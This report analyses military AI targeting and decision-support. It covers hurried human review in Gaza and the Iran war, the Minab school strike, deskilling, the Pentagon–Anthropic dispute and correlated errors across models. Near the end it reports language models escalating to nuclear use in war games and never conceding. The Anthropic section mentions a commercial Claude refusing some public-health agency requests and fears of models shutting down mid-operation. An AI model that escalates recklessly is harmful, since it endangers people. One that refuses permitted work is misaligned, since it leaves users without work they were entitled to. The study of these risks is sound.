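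Pressure on reviewers is likely to grow as software takes over the steps before and after their review. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, that parts of the company's platform can run automatically until a person approves the target, after which the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave this approval on a phone or tablet, according to Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. The Decoder reports that Probasco, who co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and AEGIS, told reporters that the oversight needed for critical human review is "underinvested in now".

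### Gospel and Lavender

Israel sped up its targeting earlier. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before the army introduced it, which works out to a roughly 730-fold increase.

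How carefully people checked the output is disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 people an hour. The check would also miss most errors, because most people wrongly marked as militants would presumably be men too.

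The Israeli army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Lawyers must also sign off every target, even if there are hundreds in a day, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. Mimran, an expert on military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media about joining deliberations where a team weighed the intelligence, risks, military gain and legality of an attack. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of decisions made in seconds.

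These accounts may not contradict each other. Mimran was discussing Gospel, and the officers were discussing Lavender. Approvals could also take 20 seconds even if an analyst and a lawyer must approve each target, since that rule does not increase the number of lawyers. The anonymous officers cannot show how common such quick approvals were across the army. Records of when reviewers opened and closed each file would largely settle the question.

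There is another reason to doubt that hurried checks explain the deaths in Gaza. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Israeli commanders knew almost everything about the places they struck, including how many people a strike would probably kill. If so, longer reviews would have saved few lives, because the commanders had already accepted those deaths.

Israeli and American practice may also differ. Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation than any US commander*, citing The Economist, reports that a general who knows both countries' operations said Israel gives its targeting software more autonomy than the general would ever have received. Israeli planners came to the joint preparations for the Iran war with thousands of targets already matched to munitions.

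### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit a primary school and the pharmacy next to it in Minab, southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than ten years earlier.

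The evidence about the cause comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously about an unfinished inquiry. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), one official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and adds that the military's computer systems did not exchange the information. O'Connor summarises media reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

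Staff cuts may have made the error more likely. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had slashed the Pentagon office that worked on preventing civilian harm. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said staff already knew the lists were out of date.

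Reports disagree about AI's role. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and thought AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays those findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

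Both accounts could be right. People could have left an old record in the database, and software could then have turned it into a recommendation that reviewers trusted. The later account is somewhat more credible because investigators had spent months looking by then, but the public still cannot read their report.

The role of Anthropic's language model, Claude, is also unclear. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school.

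Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that the company's leadership did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a human made the final decision. That is probably true, but it leaves open how long the person had to decide and what was on the screen.

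The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

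On the evidence so far, more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the target file. Albergotti explains that unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the building was military. An hour with the same outdated record would probably have changed nothing, but ten minutes and an internet search might have revealed the school. The assumed 80% catch rate therefore can't apply to every kind of error, and it could be close to zero for a mistake in a database that everyone shares.

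### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor, argue that faster target production could make wars more destructive even if the software makes no mistakes. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never requires a force to attack a lawful target. Forces leave many lawful targets alone because an attack seems wrong or pointless, or because they lack the capacity, and software removes much of that last limit.

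Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The AI system would generate 18,250 targets in a year, more than 180 times as many. The law forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but commanders apply this test to one attack at a time. If each strike passed the test and killed one civilian on average, yearly civilian deaths could rise from 100 to 18,250 without any unlawful attacks. Shereshevsky stresses that the argument is theoretical and not based on empirical findings.

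States might also strike just as widely without AI, which Shereshevsky acknowledges as a major open question. Armed forces destroyed whole cities long before they had such software. RUSI's account of Gaza also supports this possibility, since it attributes the deaths to what commanders were willing to accept.

Producing targets faster leads directly to more strikes if aircraft are waiting for approved targets, but it only lengthens the target list if the force is short of aircraft or munitions. An army whose lawyers require a file on every target is more likely to have aircraft waiting, because it cannot simply bomb a district. The Israeli figure of 50 targets a year suggests that finding and documenting targets used to be slow enough to limit the number of strikes.

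The same thing may have happened in the Iran campaign. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. They could apparently strike faster than their staff, even with AI, could find targets worth striking. But O'Connor compares this with remarks by an American general during the Korean War, so a force can run out of targets without AI. The argument about restraint is plausible, particularly for forces that check each target's legality, but nobody has measured the effect.

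### Can better precision make up for more strikes?

Supporters of military AI argue that it will protect civilians by making attacks more precise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's demonstration, at an exhibition in Washington, of software that looks for signs of civilians in or near a proposed target. Albergotti's sources think such software could have spotted the changes at the Minab school. A company's demonstration is weak evidence of performance in war, but the task suits a computer, because people get bored comparing thousands of old and new images.

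Greater precision reduces total harm only if the harm from each strike falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes grows. If software halves the harm from each strike and the force carries out ten times as many, total harm rises fivefold. In Shereshevsky's illustration, which involves a much larger increase in strikes, each strike would have to do 99.5% less harm to keep the total the same.

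Forces can also choose how to use the time software saves. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalls planners saying in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take over 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would suffer. Software could let a force meet that same standard in a day, or attack 45 times as many targets. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

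### Minimum review times, caps and stricter thresholds

A minimum review time is the most direct remedy. If each target must receive ten minutes, 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts can approve at most 960 a day, and commanders who want more approvals must find more reviewers. But a reviewer can keep a file open for ten minutes without thinking about it for that long. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan warns that judgement at high speed becomes procedural, and wants reviewers to have training and authority as well as time.

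Some decisions cannot wait for a ten-minute review. A crew with eight seconds to stop a missile needs an exemption, and a unit that has found a launcher about to fire might need one too, but a strike on a school-sized building from a list compiled over decades can wait. A force could therefore set the minimum review time by type of target and require a senior officer to record the reason for every exception.

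An expiry date on approvals would probably prevent more errors like the one at Minab than a longer check would. Each approval would lapse after, say, a month unless a reviewer compared new images with old ones and searched public sources. Rechecking 13,000 targets every month at ten minutes each would take about 2,170 hours, or roughly 14 full-time staff, which is a small number for a force that can strike that many targets in 38 days.

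A cap on output would limit the number of recommendations to what the reviewers on duty can check. It would prevent queues and be easy to audit. However, the software would determine which targets people never see. A force could also get around a daily cap by stockpiling targets before a war, as Israel did with its Iranian targets, so the targets would need expiry dates. A country that feared for its survival would be unlikely to keep a cap that its enemy had not accepted.

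Neither measure does much about lawful harm that commanders foresee and accept. To limit that harm, Shereshevsky suggests treating a strike that relied on decision-support software as presumptively illegal if the civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

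A limit on each strike does not cap deaths across the whole war, so a force would also need to track the running total. The threshold also relies on an estimate made before the strike. If the file on the Minab school described a military building, the estimate of children inside was presumably zero, and no threshold would have stopped the missiles. A force that wants to prevent both the deaths it expects and those it fails to foresee because its information is outdated therefore needs stricter thresholds and fresher information.

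Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Random sampling would be a poor check. If four of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. Investigators would have to examine every strike, compare it with reports from people on the ground, and correct the database before the next day's target list. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

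## Loss of skill, fallback capacity and independence from suppliers

Most remedies for hurried checking need people who can do the work without the software, and those people become scarce as a force delegates more. Fallback capacity means the people, skills and equipment a unit would need if its AI system failed or was withdrawn. A unit can lose this capacity without anyone deciding to give it up.

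### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

At a missile battery, an air-defence aid labels the tracks, so the operators identify fewer aircraft themselves. The aid works well, and headquarters cuts three posts. The school that trains operators then replaces its weeks on flight routes and radio procedure with training on the aid's screens. A few years later, the instructors who knew the old method retire. Each decision is reasonable given the one before, but makes it harder to return to the old method.

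Experienced operators who lose a skill may recover it with a refresher course, but new operators who never learned it need the full course and someone able to teach it.

Staff turnover soon makes the second problem the larger one. Suppose 300 operators can identify aircraft by hand on the day the aid arrives, and a third of all operators leave and are replaced each year. About 89 of the original operators remain after three years and about 40 after five. Even if those 40 have forgotten nothing, the other 260 have never identified aircraft by hand.

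When operators lose a skill, they also become less able to check the software's work. An operator who can no longer identify aircraft cannot properly check the labels the software gives them, because that means identifying each aircraft again. People can sometimes check other kinds of work they could not produce themselves, as when an officer compares the figures in a report with the original records.

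The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. If Maven failed, the 20 or so people who apparently identified targets for the Iran campaign could not do the work that 2,000 analysts did in 2003, and the systems it replaced might be gone. An attacking force could respond by striking fewer targets, but a battery under attack could not choose to face fewer threats.

### What researchers have measured

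Armed forces have published few comparisons of people's skill before and after a unit adopts AI. One of the few relevant military experiments tested single decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets control a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and decided each time whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of AI software, and some of those labels were wrong.

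The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may explain why the cadets ignored them. The experiment did not test how months of reliance would affect a person's skill.

Medicine has a more direct measurement. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

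The doctors were experienced, so this was a loss of existing skill or a change in how they used it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors had kept doing some examinations without AI, so lack of practice is an unlikely cause. They may have got used to waiting for a prompt and searched less carefully when they worked without the AI. If so, occasional practice without a tool may not be enough to protect a skill.

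Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan its instruments despite long reliance on automation. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The study did not test them before they came to rely on automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused these weaknesses.

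Evidence on whether AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place comes from schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where they couldn't use it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

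None of these results transfers directly to a missile crew. The Polish task is the most similar, because both jobs involve searching a screen for something that software usually points out. But doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of patients, whereas only ten of the 10,000 tracks in the earlier example were hostile, so operators get far less practice with the cases that matter. Armed forces, however, spend much of peacetime training and can order people to practise, which is rare in hospitals.

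A modest loss of skill could still be serious. Suppose operators catch 90% of wrong labels, and that share falls by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, to about 71%. They would miss about 29% of the errors instead of 10%, and the battery would shoot down almost three times as many airliners.

### Whether moral judgement fades too

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, raised a related worry in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). As Dobos and colleagues set out the argument, ethical judgement is the skill of noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, reaching a decision and acting on it. People get better at this only through practice. If a machine handles the routine cases, people lose that practice. Some cases will always be beyond the machine, and people will have to judge those without enough practice.

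Suppose operators used to bring the battery commander 20 doubtful tracks a week. Each time, the commander had to choose between waiting, which endangered the airfield, and firing, which endangered whoever was in the aircraft. The aid now resolves 19 of every 20. The one left for the commander is probably the hardest, perhaps a damaged bomber whose pilot may be trying to surrender.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that deferring to a machine is a habit that could weaken an officer's judgement, even while AI makes the staff's decisions more accurate. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by habit. They do not oppose the technology, and they add that someone who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

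The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the decline it predicts. It also assumes that people defer to the machine, which the Australian cadets did not. Much also depends on whether the routine cases were good practice. A commander who waved through 19 easy tracks a week may have learned little from them, and might learn more from one difficult exercise followed by a serious discussion.

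Unaided human judgement is not always worth preserving as it is. In one of the two scenes in the Australian experiment, the published estimates imply that cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, so most would have shot someone who posed no threat. In the other scene, they chose correctly about 95% of the time.

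Automation can also prevent errors that people make under stress. Lauren Kahn, writing for Perry World House, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tried to help would make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that automating such work can free people to make larger choices, including whether an attack is lawful.

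The catapult is a favourable example because engineers can calculate the right answer for a launch. For decisions that can't be calculated, such as whether to hold fire on a bomber that may be surrendering, a tool could do more good in training. It might show commanders difficult past cases, ask for a decision and its reasons before revealing what happened, and let an instructor question the answer. The Turkish trial suggests that these design details matter.

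### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A force can also lose access to its AI software when its people's skills have already declined. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department.

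On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a status Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

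Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon had up to six months to comply. The war with Iran began the next day. Although the Pentagon had just called Claude a risk to national security, it was reportedly using the model in the war through Maven.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the challenges went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

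On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. For now, the Pentagon apparently can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but cannot bar its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

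On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

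### What each side feared

The evidence in the California case makes it unlikely that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, as a Pentagon memo warned it could. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. An installed model does not change by itself. To update it, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

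Other versions of the fear are harder to dismiss. A company could train its own preferences into a model before delivery, although the government conceded that this risk is no greater with Claude than with other opaque models. A model can also refuse work without anyone intending it to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. A crew with eight seconds to decide would not have time to call.

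Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the general case for the Pentagon, arguing that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to punish one that stated its terms openly and offered to help with the switch, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use Claude for work the model could not do safely. Anthropic's restrictions were weak protection against this because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. Anyone who relies on a supplier's restrictions to prevent misuse should therefore examine the force's own tests and rules, since only those apply after delivery.

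The dispute may also make suppliers more hesitant to tell a military customer that their product is unfit for a task. Armed forces need to hear about a model's weaknesses, and its developer often knows them best. Anthropic expected the designation to cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and 38 employees of AI companies told the court that such measures would discourage professional debate.

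Both fears grow with reliance on one model. The Pentagon would have had less reason to threaten to compel its supplier if it could have switched to a tested alternative in a week. The order to stop using Claude came from the Pentagon's own government, so a continuity plan limited to cyberattacks, technical faults and bankrupt suppliers would not have covered it.

### Keeping a way back

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Drinkall lists defence contracts from 2024 and 2025 with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Scale AI as well as Anthropic. But having a contract with a supplier does not mean its model is ready to replace another. Vetting Anthropic for classified work took 18 months, while the Pentagon's technology chief gave staff 180 days to remove its products. A backup supplier is useful only if the force has already cleared its model, connected it to military systems and tested it with the people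 who would use it.

Some units discover that they depend on software only when they lose access to it. Three days after Trump's order, the US health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A force could keep an up-to-date list of each unit's alternatives and dependencies, including AI inside contractors' products, which may not carry the model's name. The list should also distinguish the model from the platform around it, because replacing Claude within Maven is probably much easier than replacing Maven.

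To gain time after a dispute with a developer, a force could negotiate the right to keep running the current version of a model for, say, two years, since an installed model keeps working without its developer. It could also keep a second model that it can run itself, such as one built on Meta's Llama, whose weights are available for download. Such a model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, and it needs its own staff and test record. It also gives less protection than it seems to if it shares the first model's flaws.

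People also need skills to fall back on. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn the basic staff processes both with and without AI, partly because they may have to plan when it is unavailable. If the battery adopted the one-in-twenty check on the aid's labels, its operators would also get practice in their daily work, identifying about 1,000 airliners a year by hand. Longer drills should include rare and morally difficult cases, which ordinary traffic seldom provides.

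Drills reveal a decline only if there is an earlier score to compare with, so a crew's speed and accuracy when working by hand should be recorded before headquarters cuts the posts. Without that record, a poor result could mean either that the crew has lost skill or that it was never any better.

### A shutdown test for the air-defence aid

The most informative drill is to switch off the AI aid without warning and measure how long the air-defence battery can keep working. The crew should use a simulator or have another battery cover the airfield, because the drill is meant to find the point at which their battery fails.

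Suppose five new tracks appear each minute at busy times, and an operator needs 40 seconds to identify one by hand. Two operators can identify three a minute, so the backlog grows by two a minute. If the commander considers 20 unidentified aircraft the most the battery can tolerate, the backlog reaches that limit in ten minutes. The table shows how much this time depends on the operators' skill, and what happens if two trained reserves arrive when the limit is reached.

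| Time to identify a track | Backlog reaches 20 if no reserves come | Backlog after two reserves arrive at minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | After 20 minutes | Clears in about 3 minutes |
| 40 seconds | After 10 minutes | Clears in 20 minutes |
| 60 seconds | After about 7 minutes | Keeps growing |

All these times are assumptions, which the test is meant to replace with measurements. Four operators can keep up with the traffic if they take 40 seconds but not if they take a minute, so minimum staffing cannot be a fixed number of people.

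The reserves could be part-time. Two people from other jobs on the airfield who trained one day a month would spend 24 working days a year between them, compared with roughly 440 for two permanent operators. They would have to be close by, because if they arrived after 30 minutes instead of ten, a crew that took 40 seconds per track would face a backlog of 60 tracks and need another hour to clear it.

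Testers should measure wrong identifications as well as speed, because a crew can clear a backlog by guessing. They should also run the test at night and for a full shift. At two new tracks a minute, two operators can keep up but are busy two-thirds of the time, and they may fall behind after several hours as they tire.

A battery that fails the test must restore its staffing or skill, or decide beforehand what it will stop doing. For example, it might ask air traffic controllers to close the civilian corridor, and fire only at tracks that move like missiles. That would leave the airfield open to slow drones, so the airfield's commander should know the plan before an attack. The crew should repeat the test whenever its membership changes, since a battery that lasts 20 minutes in March may last seven in September if one experienced operator leaves.

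## Failures that spread between systems and between opponents

A shutdown test shows how one battery performs when its own software fails. But the battery's labels also go to other units, and other batteries may run the same software. A team that assesses each system alone will miss errors that pass from one system to the next and flaws that disable many units at once. DAGR's dependency calculation adds part of one system's score to another's, but it doesn't show whether two checks would fail on the same aircraft.

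### How a wrong label gains support

Suppose the battery shares its labels with a regional headquarters and with a radar aircraft. An airliner strays off course, and the error grows in four steps:

1. The air-defence aid labels the airliner "hostile". The radar aircraft sees the same airliner but can't identify it, so its software copies the battery's label.
2. At headquarters, fusion software, which merges reports from several sensors into one picture, receives two "hostile" reports and marks the track "confirmed by two sources".
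3. Planning software receives a confirmed hostile track near an airfield and recommends sending fighters.
4. A language model writes a report that several sensors have confirmed a hostile aircraft. The battery's commander reads it and takes it as support for the label on the screen.

The commander now has four outputs that agree, all based on one mistake. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, three of the aid's twelve "hostile" labels were wrong, or one in four. If a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors also labeled a track hostile, the chance that the label was wrong would fall to about one in 9,000, but it would stay at one in four if the second system copied the first.

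Similar chains occur among AI agents in civilian work. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes an audit of 824 logs from groups of agents, in which annotators examined every message between agents. The audit found that a single early error could spread along the chain and ruin the whole task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the next agent accepts the error as valid input. The error may go unchecked because agents that run on the same model share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other, and because agents often lose track of the overall goal.

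Failures can also spread through the people who work with AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, August 2026) classifies cascading failures across four stages of shared work: dividing up the tasks, working together, giving feedback and long-term adoption. It groups the risks into six clusters: misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear responsibility, lost skills, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI. One cluster can set off another. For example, people with too much output to verify take shortcuts, which leads to misplaced trust. Long reliance on the machine also weakens their skills, which makes them rely on it even more. A remedy can also start a cascade, as when detailed explanations overload the people they were meant to help.

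The taxonomy is based on a review of literature from fields such as medicine, journalism and defence, and contains no new data. Ahmed and colleagues call the strength and direction of its links "largely untested". A team could use it to look for possible cascades, but not to estimate how likely one is.

### Common-cause failure

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as failures of several components from a shared root cause. They matter because the usual argument for adding a second check depends on the two checks failing independently.

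If two checks each miss 5% of wrong labels and their misses are independent, both miss the same wrong label 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or one time in 400. But if half of each check's misses come from a flaw they share, such as faulty data from the same radar, both checks miss the same labels in those cases, so the joint miss rate is at least 2.5%, or one in 40. More generally, if each check misses a fraction *q* of errors and a share *β* of those misses has a common cause, the joint miss rate can't fall below *βq*, however many checks there are.

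| Number of checks | No shared misses | 10% of misses shared | 50% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 2.56% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 2.50% |

Adding a third check cuts the miss rate twentyfold if the checks fail independently, but it does almost nothing if half of the misses are shared. In that case, the team would do better to work on the shared flaw. Reducing the shared portion from 50% to 25% would lower the miss rate of two checks to about 1.4%, which is lower than any number of extra checks could achieve with the original flaw.

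The same arithmetic applies to units that use the same general-purpose model. Suppose 20 batteries each have a 5% chance of being fooled by a new decoy. On average, the decoy will fool one battery, whatever software they use. If the batteries' errors are independent, the chance that it fools ten or more is about one in 90 million. If all 20 run the same model on similar data, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that it fools all of them could be close to 5%. Their fallbacks may also fail at the same time if several batteries plan to call on the same two reserves.

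In office work, errors from a shared flaw can look like agreement. If a language model misreads a maintenance rule, fifty units that use it may report the same wrong figure. A headquarters that compared their reports would be reassured because they matched.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying models from several companies protects against shared failures less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

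Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for *n* voters with average correlation *φ* gives the number of effective votes:

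*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlation predicted. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 cases, but no vote among the models could have answered those problems correctly. A vote can also reject right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than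 the best single model's 90.5%.

Engineers encountered this problem long before language models, when they had separate teams write the same program and combined the versions' outputs by vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that faulty versions failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. It also cites later work suggesting that using several versions can still improve reliability.

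Results on questions about law, language and maths are a good reason not to count a second model as an independent check until someone has measured how often both models fail on the same case. They can't show how often two classifiers would mislabel the same airliner.

### How two fast systems can escalate

Errors can also spread between opponents. Suppose two rival forces each use software that watches the other side and orders precautions. One program mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack and switches on extra radars. The other side's program detects the radars and moves missile launchers into position. The first program detects the launchers and puts aircraft on alert.

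If two opposing programs each take five seconds to respond to the other, and a commander needs two minutes to understand the situation and intervene, the programs will have made 24 moves by then. Every move may be a sensible answer to the one before, and both programs may work as designed. Testing either program alone would not reveal the danger, because it arises only when both are running. Requiring an officer to approve each move would slow the exchange, but perhaps not by much if each officer had only seconds to decide and every step looked small.

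This argument rests on reaction times. War-game experiments with language models test a different part of the problem, whether the models choose to escalate at all. They don't test the argument directly because the models take turns without time pressure.

### War games with language models

Two experiments from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are old. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the first, by Rivera and colleagues, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Five models each played eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, with ten runs of each simulation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. In the second, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), national security experts and language models played the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive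 than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

Newer models also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. The main text attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to an accident rule, which sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, but some footnotes say the model chose all-out war. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

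*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended a strike in less than 2% of answers. The models were also inconsistent. Each model received every question five times, and on average it gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the crisis questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

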